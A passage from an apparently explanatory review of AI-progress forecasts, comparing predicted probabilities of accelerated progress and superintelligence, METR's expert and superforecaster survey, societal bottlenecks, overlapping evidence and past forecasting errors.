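| Experts in METR's pilot, 2025 | Three times the 2018–2024 pace for two years, before 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot, 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% |
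| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without human help, by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027, without a slowdown | About 33% |

These percentages can't simply be ranked because they refer to such different events. Clark's event would only begin the period of full automation, and the pace of progress could slow afterwards. The threefold pace in METR's survey could happen without full automation.

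### How soon faster AI would change the world

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that happens. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they are equally critical of assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle and of treating existing institutions as fixed. If AI designs drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years, but Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether computer simulations or changes in regulation could speed up the trials. On this view, the delay depends partly on what governments and companies choose to do.

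This is mainly a claim about technology and society, so it doesn't conflict with a fast takeoff in AI software. An AI company can adopt a new coding model in days without waiting for hospitals or regulators. But Kapoor and colleagues also see AI performance on tasks with checkable answers pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones, and that gap would affect the software loop directly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If the gap persists, companies will still need people to decide what to research, and Kokotajlo's date for full automation will be too early. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

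METR's pilot found a similar split, with experts and superforecasters much closer on whether AI progress would speed up than on what would follow if it did. It asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and an increase in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimates were above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when METR told both groups to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took a threefold pace to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability and would change energy use massively. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent that.

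### Shared evidence and past mistakes

There is less independent evidence behind the forecasts than their number suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites METR's pilot, which relies on the answers of 18 people, to show that experts disagree about acceleration, while Cunningham and colleagues list the same pilot among the best evidence for acceleration. The interviews by Field and colleagues also overlap with METR's work, since several of the researchers named METR's time horizons as a sign of progress to watch.

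In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic changed many people's minds. The AI Futures Project revised its model and Christiano cited the report within two weeks. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's weakness at learning on the job limited its usefulness, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who changed their forecasts should have done so months earlier, and worries that some are now overreacting. Because these people were responding to the same report, their changed forecasts don't independently confirm it, particularly since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

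Research papers share authors too. Chan's co-authors include Davidson and Eth, whose work for Forethought supplies much of the theory. They also include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The company authors may know more than outsiders, but their employers can benefit if investors expect rapid progress.

However, an employer's interests don't predict a person's forecast very well. Erdil works for a leading AI company but is among the more sceptical forecasters. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks only for himself. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. That would greatly hurt OpenAI's business, so his forecast seems unlikely to be promotion.

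Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. The expert panel underestimated AI's scores on hard tasks, and the AI Futures Project's August model underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. But experts expected AI to save METR's experienced developers a lot of time in early 2025, and it slowed them down. Participants in the online survey about 2025 were roughly right about benchmarks, but they overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI and underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Moving every forecast earlier would correct some of these errors and make others worse.
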